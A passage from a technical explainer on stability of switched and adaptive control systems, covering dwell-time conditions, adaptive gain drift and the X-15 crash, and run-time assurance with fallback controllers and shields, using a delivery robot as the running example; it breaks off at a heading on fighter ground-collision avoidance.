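Some systems need no limit on switching. If the same function V, called a common Lyapunov function, decreases in every mode, it keeps decreasing whatever the order and timing of the modes. In the one-variable model, V = x² was a common Lyapunov function for the drive and slow modes.

The paving and leaves modes cannot have a common Lyapunov function, because alternating them every second makes the state grow. If a better steering design reduces the factor 2 in both modes to some smaller number c, the largest factor for one second becomes (c + √(c² + 1))/2, which is below 1 exactly when c is below 0.75. Then x² + y² falls in both modes, so the system stays stable however often the surface changes. If c is above 0.75, alternating every second diverges. Each mode alone is stable for every value of c, so testing the modes separately cannot reveal the 0.75 limit.

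A common function can also cover wind and switching together. Bychkov extends the recovery deadline to this case by taking the slowest rate k and the largest ratio ρ/k among the modes. If the robot beyond the kerb switches between drive and slow in any order, its guaranteed recovery time rises from 1.7 to 4.9 seconds. The calculation has to leave out stop mode because a robot that stands still never recovers. Bychkov applies the theorem to services that move between servers or fail over to a standby machine. These case studies are analytical, and the theorem applies only if a common function exists for the machines involved.

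### Dwell time and average dwell time

If no common function exists, each mode can have its own. Bychkov traces this method of multiple Lyapunov functions to Michael Branicky. The active mode's function falls, but when the mode changes, another function takes over and may start from a higher value. Suppose that each function falls at a rate of at least λ in its own mode, and that a switch raises the value by at most a factor μ. After N switches in time t,

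V(t) ≤ μᴺ · e^(−λt) · V(0).

If switches come on average at least τ apart, N is roughly t/τ, and the right-hand side behaves like e^((ln μ/τ − λ)t). It goes to zero if

τ > ln μ / λ.

The time between switches must be long enough for the decay to cancel the jump. *Stability in terms of two measures of solutions* (2016) derives the same condition for much more complicated systems, with delays and random disturbances.

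*A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) credits Morse and Hespanha with the concepts of dwell time and average dwell time. A switching pattern has average dwell time τ if the number of switches in any period of length T is at most N₀ + T/τ. This limits only the average switching rate, because the constant N₀ allows for bursts of rapid switching.

For paving, take V₁ = x² + 64y², and for leaves, V₂ = 64x² + y². In its own mode, each function falls to at most 41 percent of its value per second, so λ = 0.89. A switch can multiply the value by up to μ = 64. Stability is therefore guaranteed if the average time between switches exceeds (ln 64)/0.89 = 4.16/0.89, or about 4.7 seconds. The robot may cross a few narrow patches of leaves in quick succession, provided that longer stretches follow and keep the average above this bound.

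Such a burst can still cause an accident. In the example, alternating between modes for four seconds multiplied the state by almost twenty, and an average dwell time of five seconds allows that much switching if N₀ is large enough. The guarantee is only that the error eventually dies out, so the robot may leave the pavement before it does.

A minimum stay of five seconds in each mode is a stricter requirement than an average of five seconds, so a number that is sufficient as a minimum may fail as an average. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2024), in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, give an example of such a failure. They also give conditions on multiple Lyapunov functions that are necessary and sufficient for stability under an average dwell time. Suitable functions therefore exist whenever the system is stable, and a designer who finds none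 may have missed them or may have an unstable system.

Later work extends or sharpens the condition. *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2023) treats nonlinear modes. *Graph-Based Minimum Dwell Time and Average Dwell Time Computations* (2014) accounts for which mode can follow which, so that a large jump counts for less if the system must make several harmless switches before repeating it. *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* points out that a system can even spend most of its time in unstable modes and still converge. For example, if a recurring steering fault gives ẋ = 0.1x for four seconds and normal steering then gives ẋ = −0.5x for one second, the offset shrinks by about 10 percent in every five-second cycle.

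### Robots that switch objectives

Switching can also change which quantities a robot controls. An arm with three motors can control three quantities at once, such as the two coordinates of a gripper and the angle of one joint, and a new task may require a different three. Mizzoni, van Goor and colleagues (2025) prove a dwell-time condition for this case in *Switching Among Feedback-Linearizing Output Sets (Melds)*. Their controllers cancel the arm's nonlinear dynamics, so the error in each controlled quantity decays exponentially. After a switch, the arm must reduce a different set of errors, which may be large even if the old ones were almost zero.

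The required stay, after an initial period that depends on the starting errors, is

τ = (1/α) · ln[L·C·p·(ε + N) / ε].

Here α is the slowest decay rate, C limits how far errors can overshoot, p is the number of controlled quantities, and L limits how much an error can grow when the controller converts it from one set of quantities to another. The designer chooses the tolerance ε. N measures how badly the targets conflict. For example, when the gripper is exactly at its active target, a joint angle may still differ from its inactive target. At the end of each required stay, the error in every quantity, active or not, is at most ε + N.

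Like ln μ/λ, the formula divides a logarithm of the possible jump by a decay rate, but longer stays cannot reduce the error bound below N. With α = 1 per second, L·C = 2, p = 3 and N = 5 centimetres, tightening the tolerance from one centimetre to one millimetre raises the required stay from 3.6 seconds to 5.7, but lowers the error bound only from 6 centimetres to 5.1. To lower it much further, the designer has to make the targets compatible. The proof that the arm stays within its safe region also requires N to be small compared with the distance to the region's edge.

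Mizzoni and colleagues simulated an arm with three joints and two suction grippers. A person puts down items at irregular times, and the controller regulates five sets of quantities in turn, switching every two to five seconds. A quantity in two consecutive sets keeps converging undisturbed across the switch, as the theory predicts. They did not report the required dwell time for this arm, so the simulation does not show how tight the bound is. The proof assumes an exact model and excludes positions near a singularity, where the arm can no longer move in some direction.

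### Slow variation

Many surroundings change gradually, for instance when leaves accumulate over an afternoon. A classical theorem shows that when the change is slow enough, we can prove the system stable by freezing the law of motion at each instant and checking that every frozen law is stable. The paving and leaves example shows that this check is not enough when the change is fast.

Let ẋ = A(t)x, where x now stands for the whole state. For each frozen A, solve the equation AᵀP + PA = −I for the matrix P, where I is the identity matrix. The function V = xᵀPx would then fall at the rate |x|² if A stayed fixed. Since A changes, P changes too, which adds the term xᵀṖx to the rate of change of V. As long as this term stays smaller than |x|², V still falls. A short calculation shows that this is the case if

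‖Ȧ‖ < 1/(2p²),

by some fixed margin, where p is the largest norm that P reaches along the way.

In continuous time, the paving mode is ẋ = −0.69x + 4y, ẏ = −0.69y, and leaves again swap the roles of x and y. If the surface changes from paving to leaves through a mixture of the two laws, the law halfway is ẋ = −0.69x + 2y, ẏ = 2x − 0.69y. When x and y are equal, both grow at a rate of 1.31 per second. This frozen law is therefore unstable, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the change, however slowly it happens.

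Suppose that the factor 4 on paving fades to zero before the factor for leaves builds up. Every frozen law is then stable and the theorem applies, with p = 13.1. The factor may change by at most 0.003 per second, so it takes about 23 minutes to fade out, and the other takes another 23 to build up. By contrast, the dwell-time proof allows a sudden switch between the same two laws every five seconds. The theorem's limit is sufficient for stability but far from necessary, and here it is too cautious to be of much use.

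### Path-complete Lyapunov functions

A common Lyapunov function may exist but be hard to find, because computers usually search among quadratic functions and a function that works may not be quadratic. Suppose two robots travel side by side, with the left one offset from its line by x and the right one by y. When the left robot leads, both move to nine tenths of its offset, so (x, y) becomes (0.9x, 0.9x). When the right robot leads, the left robot moves to nine tenths of the right robot's offset and the right robot overcorrects to the other side of its line, so (x, y) becomes (0.9y, −0.9y). After each step, both offsets are at most nine tenths the size of the larger previous one, so they shrink to zero whatever the order of leaders.

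No quadratic function V = ax² + 2bxy + cy² proves this. When the left robot leads, V falls from (1, 0) only if 0.81(a + 2b + c) < a. When the right robot leads, V falls from (0, 1) only if 0.81(a − 2b + c) < c. Adding these inequalities gives 1.62(a + c) < a + c, which is impossible because a and c are positive.

Two simple functions, Vₓ = x² and Vᵧ = y², prove it. When the left robot leads, both functions end up at 0.81 times the old Vₓ, and when the right one leads, at 0.81 times the old Vᵧ. In a graph with the two functions as nodes, an arrow labelled "left leads" or "right leads" means that the function at its head, after such a step, is smaller than the function at its tail was before. The "left leads" arrows run from Vₓ to both nodes, and the "right leads" arrows run from Vᵧ to both nodes.

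A graph is path-complete if every possible sequence of modes corresponds to a path along its arrows. This graph is path-complete because before each step the path can be at the node that belongs to the next leader. Some function therefore falls at every step, whatever the order of the modes, which proves stability under arbitrary switching. A common Lyapunov function corresponds to a graph with one node. Graphs with more nodes can prove stability in more cases but take longer to compute. Even so, no algorithm can decide in general whether all products of a given set of matrices stay bounded.

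Ninite, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Optimal Control of Arbitrarily Switched Systems*, extended the method from stability to cost. They compute a controller φ together with an upper limit V on everything it will ever cost. The basic condition is

V(x) ≥ c(x, φ(x)) + V(next x) for every possible mode,

where c is the cost of the current step. Adding up this inequality along any sequence of modes shows that V(x) is at least the total future cost, even in the worst sequence. A single quadratic V may be far too high or may not exist. They therefore impose the inequality on several functions along the arrows of a path-complete graph, and combine these functions into one V and one controller.

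They tested it on a simulated building with three rooms and two internal doors. Each door can be open or closed, which gives four modes. The rooms start at 29, 19 and 29 °C and should all reach 24 °C, while the doors change at random at every step. For comparison, they used robust model predictive control, which at each step plans several steps ahead for every possible sequence of door positions. Planning five steps ahead means considering 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences.

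Across 50 simulated runs, the path-complete controller with four nodes had an average cost of 1,197, and its certified limit was 1,280. It needed 1.5 seconds of computing in advance and almost none during operation. Predictive control had an average cost of 1,487 and needed 80 seconds of computing. Adding the new V to predictive control as an estimate of the cost beyond the fifth step lowered its average cost to 1,197 but raised its computing time to 1,305 seconds.

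The simulation used random door behaviour, so it did not test the worst case. However, the worst-case cost must lie between the simulated average of 1,197 and the certified limit of 1,280, so the limit is at most about 7 percent too high. The simulation also used the same equations for the building as the design, so it does not show how the controller would perform if those equations were wrong.

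### When the environment breaks the limit

A dwell-time guarantee depends on what triggers the mode change. A controller that chooses its own modes can wait. The robot arm, for example, could leave an item for a few seconds before turning to it. But if a person steps out in front of the delivery robot, the robot has to leave drive mode at once, even if it entered that mode a second ago. The dwell time needed for stability then conflicts with the quick reaction needed for safety, and only a common or path-complete function removes the conflict.

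The environment may change modes sooner than the dwell time allows, but a robot can sometimes influence the timing. If patches of leaves and paving are each three metres long, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second changes surface every two seconds, which is too often. At 0.6 metres per second or less, it spends at least five seconds on each surface, which is long enough provided that the two laws of motion do not depend on speed. Slowing down does not let a robot control changes caused by gusty wind or another driver, and an attacker could time the changes to do the most damage. If the modes change at random with known probabilities, a designer can settle for convergence on average.

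A guarantee for arbitrary switching covers only switching among the modes the designer has listed. Ninite and colleagues explicitly assume that the law of every mode is known and that the only uncertainty is which one applies. In the example, half-covered paving was not on the list, and its halfway law was unstable although both listed modes were stable. A common quadratic function that falls in two linear modes also falls in every mixture of them, so with the factor c below 0.75, the robot would be safe on half-covered paving too. This protection does not extend to surfaces such as ice, whose law is not a mixture of the listed modes.

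A longer list also makes the design harder, because one fixed controller has to work in every mode on it. If ice is on the list, the designer may have to choose steering so gentle that the robot responds sluggishly on dry paving, where it spends most of its time.

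## Adapting the controller while the environment changes

A robot that could find out how the ground responds to its steering, and adjust to match, would not have to use one gentle setting on both ice and dry paving. Advocates of adaptive control want such controllers wherever conditions vary widely. An early test case was the X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the pressure of the oncoming air ranged from almost zero at the top of a flight to 1,889 pounds per square foot. A tail movement that turned the aircraft sharply in dense air did nothing in thin air.

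### The simplest adaptive law

Suppose the pavement falls away on both sides of its centre line, so that the robot rolls outwards faster the further off the line it is. With x as the offset and u as the steering correction,

ẋ = ax + u,

where the designer does not know the constant a. The controller steers back in proportion to the offset, u = −kx, which gives ẋ = (a − k)x. Any fixed gain k above a would bring the robot back. Since a is unknown, the controller instead raises k for as long as the robot is off the line:

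k̇ = gx²,

where g sets the speed of adaptation. To prove that this works, take

V = x²/2 + (k − a − 1)²/(2g).

The first term measures the offset and the second measures how far k is from a + 1, which would be an adequate gain. Nobody can compute V without knowing a, but the proof only needs its rate of change:

V̇ = xẋ + (k − a − 1)k̇/g = (a − k)x² + (k − a − 1)x² = −x².

The unknown a cancels. V never rises, so x and k stay bounded, and the integral of x² over all time is at most the starting value of V. Because ẋ is also bounded, x cannot keep returning to large values without making that integral infinite, so x goes to zero. Control theorists call this step Barbalat's lemma.

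The controller returns the robot to the line without determining a. The two equations keep gx² + (k − a)² constant, so the largest offset and the final gain can be calculated exactly. If a = 0.5, g = 1 and the robot starts half a metre off the line with k = 0, the offset first grows to 71 centimetres and k ends at 1.21, not at a + 1 = 1.5. If a = 1 instead, the offset grows to 1.12 metres, so the robot leaves the pavement before it converges. Adapting ten times faster in this second case limits the offset to 59 centimetres but raises the final gain from 2.12 to 2.87.

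### Where the proof breaks

If a changes with time, the rate of change of V gains a term:

V̇ = −x² − (k − a − 1)ȧ/g.

This term is positive when a rises while k is below a + 1. Suppose the robot has settled with k = 1.21 and then reaches a steeper stretch where a = 2. An offset of one centimetre grows to 79 centimetres in about six seconds. Starting closer to the line only delays this, because the gain cannot rise until the offset is large. If a has an upper limit, k eventually exceeds it and the robot converges. But k never falls, so the robot keeps a high gain on every surface, which is what adaptation was meant to avoid.

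A persistent disturbance does more damage. A steady push w holds the robot about w/(k − a) off the line. Since x never reaches zero, k keeps growing, roughly as

k ≈ a + (3gw²t)^(1/3).

With a = 0.5, g = 1 and a push of 0.1 metres per second, k is about 5 after an hour and 14 after a day. This growth, called parameter drift, is hard to notice because the offset shrinks as k grows, from two centimetres after an hour to seven millimetres after a day.

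An arbitrarily high gain is harmless in the model, but a real robot has unmodelled dynamics. If the camera and the steering motor each lag by a tenth of a second, the loop is stable only when the gain k is below about 18. The drifting gain passes this limit after about 50 hours, during which performance appears to improve. The robot then begins to swing from side to side, and the larger offsets make k grow even faster.

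### The loss of the X-15

Honeywell's MH-96, the adaptive control system carried by only the third of the three X-15 aircraft, came before proofs of this kind. Its electronics raised the gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability. A filter picked out the oscillation at the expected frequency, and a "gain changer" lowered the gain whenever the oscillation exceeded a preset size. This always kept the gain close to the highest level possible in the surrounding air, without the system having to measure the air.

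The adaptive controller flew 65 times and worked best during re-entry, where it damped out oscillations before the air pressure rose. In a simulator, it kept the aircraft flyable even when the aircraft's aerodynamic properties would have made control impossible without it. However, Thompson and Welsh found in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that pilots rated it about the same in most other phases as the fixed-gain system in the other two aircraft.

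They also describe how other signals could make the gain changer set the wrong gain. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's movements contain some oscillation at the monitored frequency, which drove the gain too low. Large, slow commands could saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation, so the gain rose too high. NASA recorded two flights on which the resulting instability made the pilot briefly lose control in roll.

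On 15 November 1967 both errors occurred on one flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* reports that one minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in a wing pod began to arc, causing an electrical disturbance that lasted almost three minutes. The noise held the gains down, which mattered in thin air because the system switched the small steering rockets on when the average gain rose above 90 percent of its range and off when it fell below 60 percent. The rockets were therefore off for most of the ballistic part of the flight, and nothing in the cockpit indicated this.

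The pilot, Major Michael Adams, switched to manual rocket control. He apparently misread his attitude display and turned the aircraft until it was flying sideways. It went into a spin at about 240,000 feet. His large commands and the fast rotation then masked the oscillation, so the gains rose to their maximum.

The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet and descended into denser air, which required a lower gain. By then the tail surfaces were swinging back and forth at their top speed of 26 degrees per second, which prevented the gain changer from reducing the pitch gain. The same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so Adams could not effectively control either. The aircraft started to break up seventeen seconds after this oscillation began, and Adams died.

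Investigators have divided the blame differently. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the original inquiry cited the pilot's workload and vertigo. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation impaired his flying during the boost phase or the experiments. They concluded that the arcing set off the accident and that the adaptive system's oscillation destroyed the aircraft. They also concluded that ground controllers had clear indications of malfunctions and could have aborted the mission. The oscillation would probably not have occurred if Adams had disengaged the adaptive system when he took manual control. Thompson and Welsh wrote that the loss could not be attributed to the adaptive concept alone, but that the concept could not be absolved, because in theory it was supposed to work despite such practical complications.

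Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, simulated the crash, representing the electrical fault as a sudden 80 percent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. Their reconstruction of the MH-96 lost control, but a modern adaptive controller, whose stability proof allows for limits on how far the surfaces can move, recovered. They concluded that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with such a controller. The simulation does not support so broad a claim because it tested recovery from a weakened tail surface, not from the electrical noise that corrupted the gains and disabled the rockets in the accident.

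The limit on how fast the tail surfaces could move sustained the final oscillation. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) changes the update law to account for limits on both the size and the speed of control movements. In its simulations of a hypersonic vehicle that is unstable without control, this controller followed commands, whereas a fixed controller and a standard adaptive one performed unacceptably.

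### The Rohrs counterexample

By 1980 control theorists had proved adaptive laws stable for broad classes of systems. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) lists the conditions of this "ideal case". The designer must know the delay, an upper limit on the complexity of the real system, and the sign of the control's effect. The robot's law also depends on knowing the sign, because if the steering were wired backwards, raising k would push the robot off the pavement.

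Charles Rohrs and colleagues published a counterexample in 1982, and a fuller account in 1985, in which only the complexity condition was false. The controller assumed the plant

2/(s + 1),

which is engineers' notation for ẏ = −y + 2u. The real plant was

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The second factor is a well-damped component that settles in about 0.3 seconds, and many designers would leave it out. Under simple feedback, the assumed plant is stable at any gain, but the real one becomes unstable above a gain of 17.03. At that gain it begins to oscillate at 16.1 radians per second, or about 2.6 times a second.

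In one simulation, the command contained a sine wave at exactly this frequency. The real plant's response lagged so far behind that it had the opposite sign to the control input, and the update law kept increasing the gain until the loop diverged. In another, the command was constant and a small sine wave disturbed the measured output. Tracking looked good at first while the gain drifted upwards, but then the output suddenly diverged. Rohrs and colleagues also concluded from a general analysis that sinusoidal disturbances of any frequency, including a constant offset, can cause such drift.

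*Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) describes most of the many replies to the counterexample as qualitative or valid only near particular operating conditions. The paper proves that a standard adaptive controller keeps all signals bounded, for any command, on a class of plants that includes the one in the counterexample. The controller uses projection, which stops the update law from moving a parameter outside a range fixed in advance. This result took three decades, and it still requires the designer to choose a suitable range, which is some of the prior knowledge that adaptation was supposed to replace.

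### Changing the update law

Leakage, also called sigma-modification, makes the gain decay unless errors keep it up:

k̇ = gx² − σk.

With σ = 0.01 and the same steady push of 0.1 metres per second, the robot's gain settles at 1.4 instead of drifting. However, the robot is less accurate, staying 12 centimetres off the line in this wind. Even in still air, the gain decays until it equals a, and the robot settles at an offset of √(σa/g), or seven centimetres, instead of converging to the line.

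A dead zone switches adaptation off while the error is smaller than a threshold d. In the same wind, the robot's gain stops growing once the offset w/(k − a) falls to d. This happens at k = 1.5 if d is ten centimetres, but at k = 20.5, above the stability limit of 18, if d is five millimetres. The designer therefore needs a rough idea of both the wind and the lags to choose d.

Other designs estimate a itself and make sure that the measurements contain enough information to do so. A signal x is persistently exciting if there are fixed numbers T and α > 0 such that

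∫ x² dt ≥ α over every period of length T.

With several unknown parameters, the signals also have to vary in enough independent ways. In the ideal case, the estimates then converge exponentially to the true values, so the estimation can tolerate small disturbances. But a robot that drives perfectly along its line provides no information about a, so it has to keep weaving to estimate it. The faster the surface changes, the shorter T must be and the more the robot has to weave.

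*Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that unmodelled dynamics generally reduce the guarantee to a limited range of starting conditions. Some theorems are stronger. *Classical Discrete-Time Adaptive Control Revisited* (2017) proves a bound of the form

|φ(n)| ≤ cλⁿ|φ(0)| + Σ cλ^(n−1−j)·(|r(j)| + |d(j)|), with λ < 1.

Here φ(n) contains the recent inputs and outputs at step n, r is the command, and d combines disturbances with the effects of unmodelled dynamics. The sum runs over all earlier steps j, and the effect of each disturbance fades geometrically, much as in input-to-state stability. The theorem does not require persistent excitation. It also allows the parameters to change, provided they stay within a known set and their total change over any period is at most a constant plus a small rate times the period's length. As with average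 dwell time, the environment may occasionally change abruptly but must change slowly on average. The small-gain theorem then shows that the loop tolerates a limited amount of unmodelled dynamics.

### L1 adaptive control

Fast adaptation keeps the robot's offset small but leaves it with a high gain. Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues (2011) say their design in *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems* combines fast adaptation with guaranteed robustness. A fast estimator works out everything that makes the system deviate from its desired motion, and a low-pass filter removes the rapid oscillations from this estimate before it reaches the motors. *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control* explains that this separates adaptation from robustness, so the estimator can be arbitrarily fast and the loop still tolerates a fixed amount of delay. Engineers can also predict the size of errors in advance,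 including those right after a disturbance.

The robot shows what critics object to. Let the desired motion be ẋ = −x, and write the real motion as ẋ = −x + u + h, where h contains all unknown effects. An infinitely fast estimator obtains h = ẋ + x − u from the measured motion. The controller cancels h through a filter with bandwidth ω:

u̇ = −ω(u + h) = −ω(ẋ + x).

Integrating gives, apart from a constant,

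u = −ωx − ω∫x dt.

This is a proportional-integral (PI) controller, the most common type in industry, with two fixed gains. It stabilises the robot only if ω is greater than a, so the designer still needs to know an upper limit on a.

Ortega and Panteley prove a similar result in *L1–"Adaptive" Control Always Converges to a Linear PI Control*, without assuming infinitely fast estimation. For systems whose full state the controller can measure, they show that L1 control equals a PI controller plus a disturbance that dies out, and that it cannot stabilise a system that the PI controller does not. *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control* (2014) shows that for systems with one state variable, the controller that L1 approaches under fast adaptation is exactly the PI controller. *L1-Adaptive Control* found that, for a simple system, adding the filter to a standard adaptive scheme worsened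 both performance and robustness.

*Voltage Control of DC Islanded Microgrids* (2018) defends L1 control against critics of this last kind, arguing that they put the filter in the wrong place. It also points out that standard adaptive schemes guarantee nothing about the transient phase, while L1 control limits the error there. Both sides can be right, because they compare L1 control with different controllers. L1 control has more predictable transients than the older adaptive laws, but in the cases that Ortega and Panteley analyse, a fixed PI controller provides that predictability more simply.

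### Switching among several models

When a jumps from 0.5 to 2, a single adaptive gain has to climb through all the values in between. A multiple-model controller instead stores several models, each with a matching gain. A supervisor compares each model's predictions with the robot's motion and selects the gain of the model with the smallest recent error. For example, the controller might use a gain of 1.5 for a = 0.5 and a gain of 3 for a = 2. If the supervisor switches to the higher gain within a second of the robot reaching the steeper stretch, an offset of one centimetre grows only to 1.6 centimetres, compared with 79 under the simplest adaptive law.

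Wind makes it hard for the supervisor to recognise which model applies. At an offset of x, the two models' predictions of the sideways speed differ by 1.5x. At one centimetre the difference is 1.5 centimetres per second, and a gust of 10 centimetres per second hides it. The offset has to reach about seven centimetres before the difference is as large as the gust. If the supervisor waits for more data, it makes fewer wrong choices but reacts later.

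The supervisor also turns the robot into a switched system, so it must wait out a dwell time between switches or keep the current model until another is clearly better. Designers can prove that the switching eventually stops if the environment is constant. If the environment keeps changing, the switching may never stop, and the guarantee then depends on the rate of change, as it did for fixed controllers. The stored models must also cover the conditions the robot meets. Designers often add an adaptive model that starts from the best stored one, which reduces the number of models needed but reintroduces drift.

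### Learned adaptation in flight

The laws so far assume that the designer knows the form of the unknown effect, such as ax. The force of wind on a drone has no such simple form. *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022) divides the problem into two parts. Before flight, a neural network learns a set of functions that describe aerodynamic forces in all winds. During flight, the network stays fixed and the controller adjusts only the coefficients with which it adds these functions together:

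force ≈ c₁φ₁(state) + … + cₙφₙ(state).

The functions φ can be complicated, but the unknown coefficients enter linearly, just as a does in ax, so a Lyapunov proof is still possible. Training needed only 12 minutes of flight data. In a wind tunnel, at wind speeds of up to 12.1 metres per second, the drone followed its path with a substantially smaller error than it did with leading nonlinear and adaptive controllers. This accuracy was measured in tests, whereas the exponential stability is a theorem and, like every such theorem, depends on how well the model, here the learned functions, fits the real forces.

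More recently, *Robust and Agile Quadrotor Flight via Adaptive Unwinding-Free Quaternion Sliding Mode Control* (2025) compared fixed-gain and adaptive versions of a robust controller on a drone mounted on a gimbal. The drone tracked a slowly changing orientation, and after 15 seconds the experimenters applied a strong wind. The fixed-gain version became unstable, probably because the disturbance exceeded the limit assumed in its design. The adaptive version raised its gains and stayed stable with less control effort, though with a visibly larger steady error. Both versions had tracked equally well before the wind, so a test in calm air would not have distinguished them.

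Learned controllers can also handle gusts, but without comparable proofs. *GustPilot* (2026) combines a learned policy, which chooses the drone's velocity, with a conventional inner loop that quickly corrects for gusts. After training with one gate and one fan, it flew a 50-gram drone through several gates in changing wind from fans. *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control* (2026) demonstrates adaptation to disturbances that change during flight, but offers no formal stability guarantee and does not consider disturbances outside the training distribution. It also warns that rapidly shifting conditions or flight data with too little information could cause "bursting", a sudden growth of errors after a period of calm. The experiments did not produce any bursting, but short tests may miss it, just as a short test would have missed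 the robot's slow drift towards a gain of 18.

It can also be unclear whether such a controller succeeds because it learned or because it has wind information. *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) separates the two effects by testing three controllers in identical simulated turbulence: a classical one, a learned one without wind information and a learned one with it.

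*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability and rates of convergence for a broad class of nonlinear systems with random noise. The controller repeatedly fits its model to past data by least squares and then acts as if the fitted model were true. The theorem allows unmodelled dynamics up to a threshold δ₀, which depends on the model, the noise and the initial history.

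If the model is a neural network, its approximation error counts as unmodelled dynamics. A larger network can reduce this error, but it can also respond more sharply to small changes in its inputs, which lowers δ₀, the threshold the error must stay under.

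## Guarding an unproven controller with a proven fallback

A neural network may steer well but be too complicated to prove stable. Engineers can leave such a controller unproven and prove only that a simpler one can always take over in time. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) treats the main controller as a black box, which may be a neural network, an optimiser or a human pilot. The proof therefore does not get harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and engineers need not repeat it after every update.

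### The Simplex architecture

In the Simplex architecture, the main controller computes a command in every control period. A monitor checks where the command would lead, and a switch passes on either that command or the fallback controller's. Only the monitor, the switch and the fallback need to be verified.

Suppose the delivery robot drives towards a parked bicycle. Let g be the gap in metres and v the speed in metres per second, and let the fallback brake at 1 metre per second squared. The robot then needs v²/2 metres to stop, so the fallback can prevent a collision only from the set

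R = {(g, v) : g ≥ v²/2}.

At 1.5 metres per second, the robot needs 1.125 metres to stop, so with only half a metre left it will hit the bicycle. The monitor must therefore test whether the state is in R, not just whether the gap is still positive.

The switch passes on the main controller's command only if the next state is also in R. Suppose the robot is moving at 1.4 metres per second, 1.2 metres from the bicycle, and the main controller commands full acceleration. A tenth of a second later the robot would be moving at 1.5 metres per second with 1.055 metres left, which is too little to stop in. The switch rejects the command and brakes. Braking from the current state takes 0.98 metres, so the robot stops in time.

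The rule is sound if R is invariant under the fallback, meaning that the fallback never takes the state out of R. If the state is in R at the start of a period, the switch either accepts a command that leads back into R or applies the fallback, so the state is also in R at the end of the period. By induction, the robot stays in R whatever the main controller proposes.

The environment enters through the size of R. If a person walks towards the robot at up to w metres per second, and the robot must be standing still when they meet, it has to start braking while

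g ≥ v²/2 + wv.

At 1.5 metres per second, the fallback takes over 2.6 metres from someone walking at 1 metre per second and 5.6 metres from someone running at 3. It takes over earlier in a faster-changing environment, and the guarantee holds as long as nobody exceeds the assumed speed.

### Computing the recovery set

Few systems have a recovery set as simple as R. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest one that any controller could achieve. It assigns to each state x a value V(x), which is the smallest safety margin that will ever occur from x onwards if the controller always acts as well as possible and the environment as badly as possible. Let l(x) be the margin at this moment, for example the gap. A computer can approximate V on a grid of states by starting with V = l and repeating

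V(x) ← min{ l(x), max over commands u of min over disturbances w of V(next x) }

until the values stop changing. The recovery set contains all states with V ≥ 0, and the best command at each of them defines a fallback. For the parked bicycle, V = g − v²/2 while the robot is moving forwards. The method gives the exact answer for the model, up to the spacing of the grid, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

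A control barrier function h avoids the grid if someone can find one. It is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. A filter then chooses the command closest to the main controller's proposal that satisfies

ḣ ≥ −αh, with α > 0.

This lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so h never becomes negative. Unlike the Lyapunov condition that Ames and colleagues found too strict, it leaves the robot free to move inside the set.

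For the bicycle, take h = g − v²/2 and let u be the acceleration, between −1 and 1. Then ḣ = −v(1 + u), and the condition becomes u ≤ αh/v − 1. At a speed of 1 metre per second, the filter permits these accelerations:

| Gap (metres) | Highest acceleration, α = 1 | Highest acceleration, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −1 |

With α = 1 the robot begins to slow down early and gently, while with α = 5 the filter interferes less with the main controller but the robot brakes harder near the end. If the gap itself were the barrier function, its derivative would be ḣ = −v, which does not contain u, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the main difficulty of the method is finding a large set that the available commands can keep invariant.

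Backup policies reduce this difficulty. The designer only has to prove that a small set B is invariant, such as the states in which the robot stands still in front of the bicycle. The monitor simulates the fallback from the next state and accepts the main controller's command if the simulated path stays within the permitted states for T seconds and ends in B. The states that pass this test form a recovery set that the designer doesn't have to write down. A longer simulation makes the set larger but lets errors in the model accumulate. The simulation usually checks only separate points in time, so a violation could occur between them.

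Even the fallback can be unproven under this scheme. If it fails to find a new safe path, the system follows the last path that passed the check. The proof then depends on the stored path, the simulation that checked it, and B.

### Shielding discrete decisions

For discrete decisions, the corresponding method is shielding. A shield removes every action that could lead to a state from which the environment can force a violation. Hobbs and colleagues mention its use in reinforcement learning, where a shield keeps a controller safe while it learns by trial and error.

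In this example, a learned controller chooses among the robot's three modes. In each step the pavement gets at most one stage more crowded, from clear to near or from near to blocked. The controller sees this and can then go down by at most one mode. The safe pairs of mode and pavement are the same six as in the computation of Δ, which excluded (drive, near) and the two pairs that violate the requirement. From any of these pairs, however the pavement changes, the controller can choose a mode that keeps the robot within the six.

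The shield therefore permits any mode while the pavement is clear, but not drive while someone is near. If the learned controller would stay in drive to save time, the shield selects slow instead. Once we include the person behind the van, the pavement can go straight from clear to blocked. The robot can drop only one mode at a time, so the pair (drive, clear) also becomes unsafe, and the shield never lets the robot go faster than slow. The designer can see from this calculation how much speed the robot loses by guarding against this one transition.

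### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

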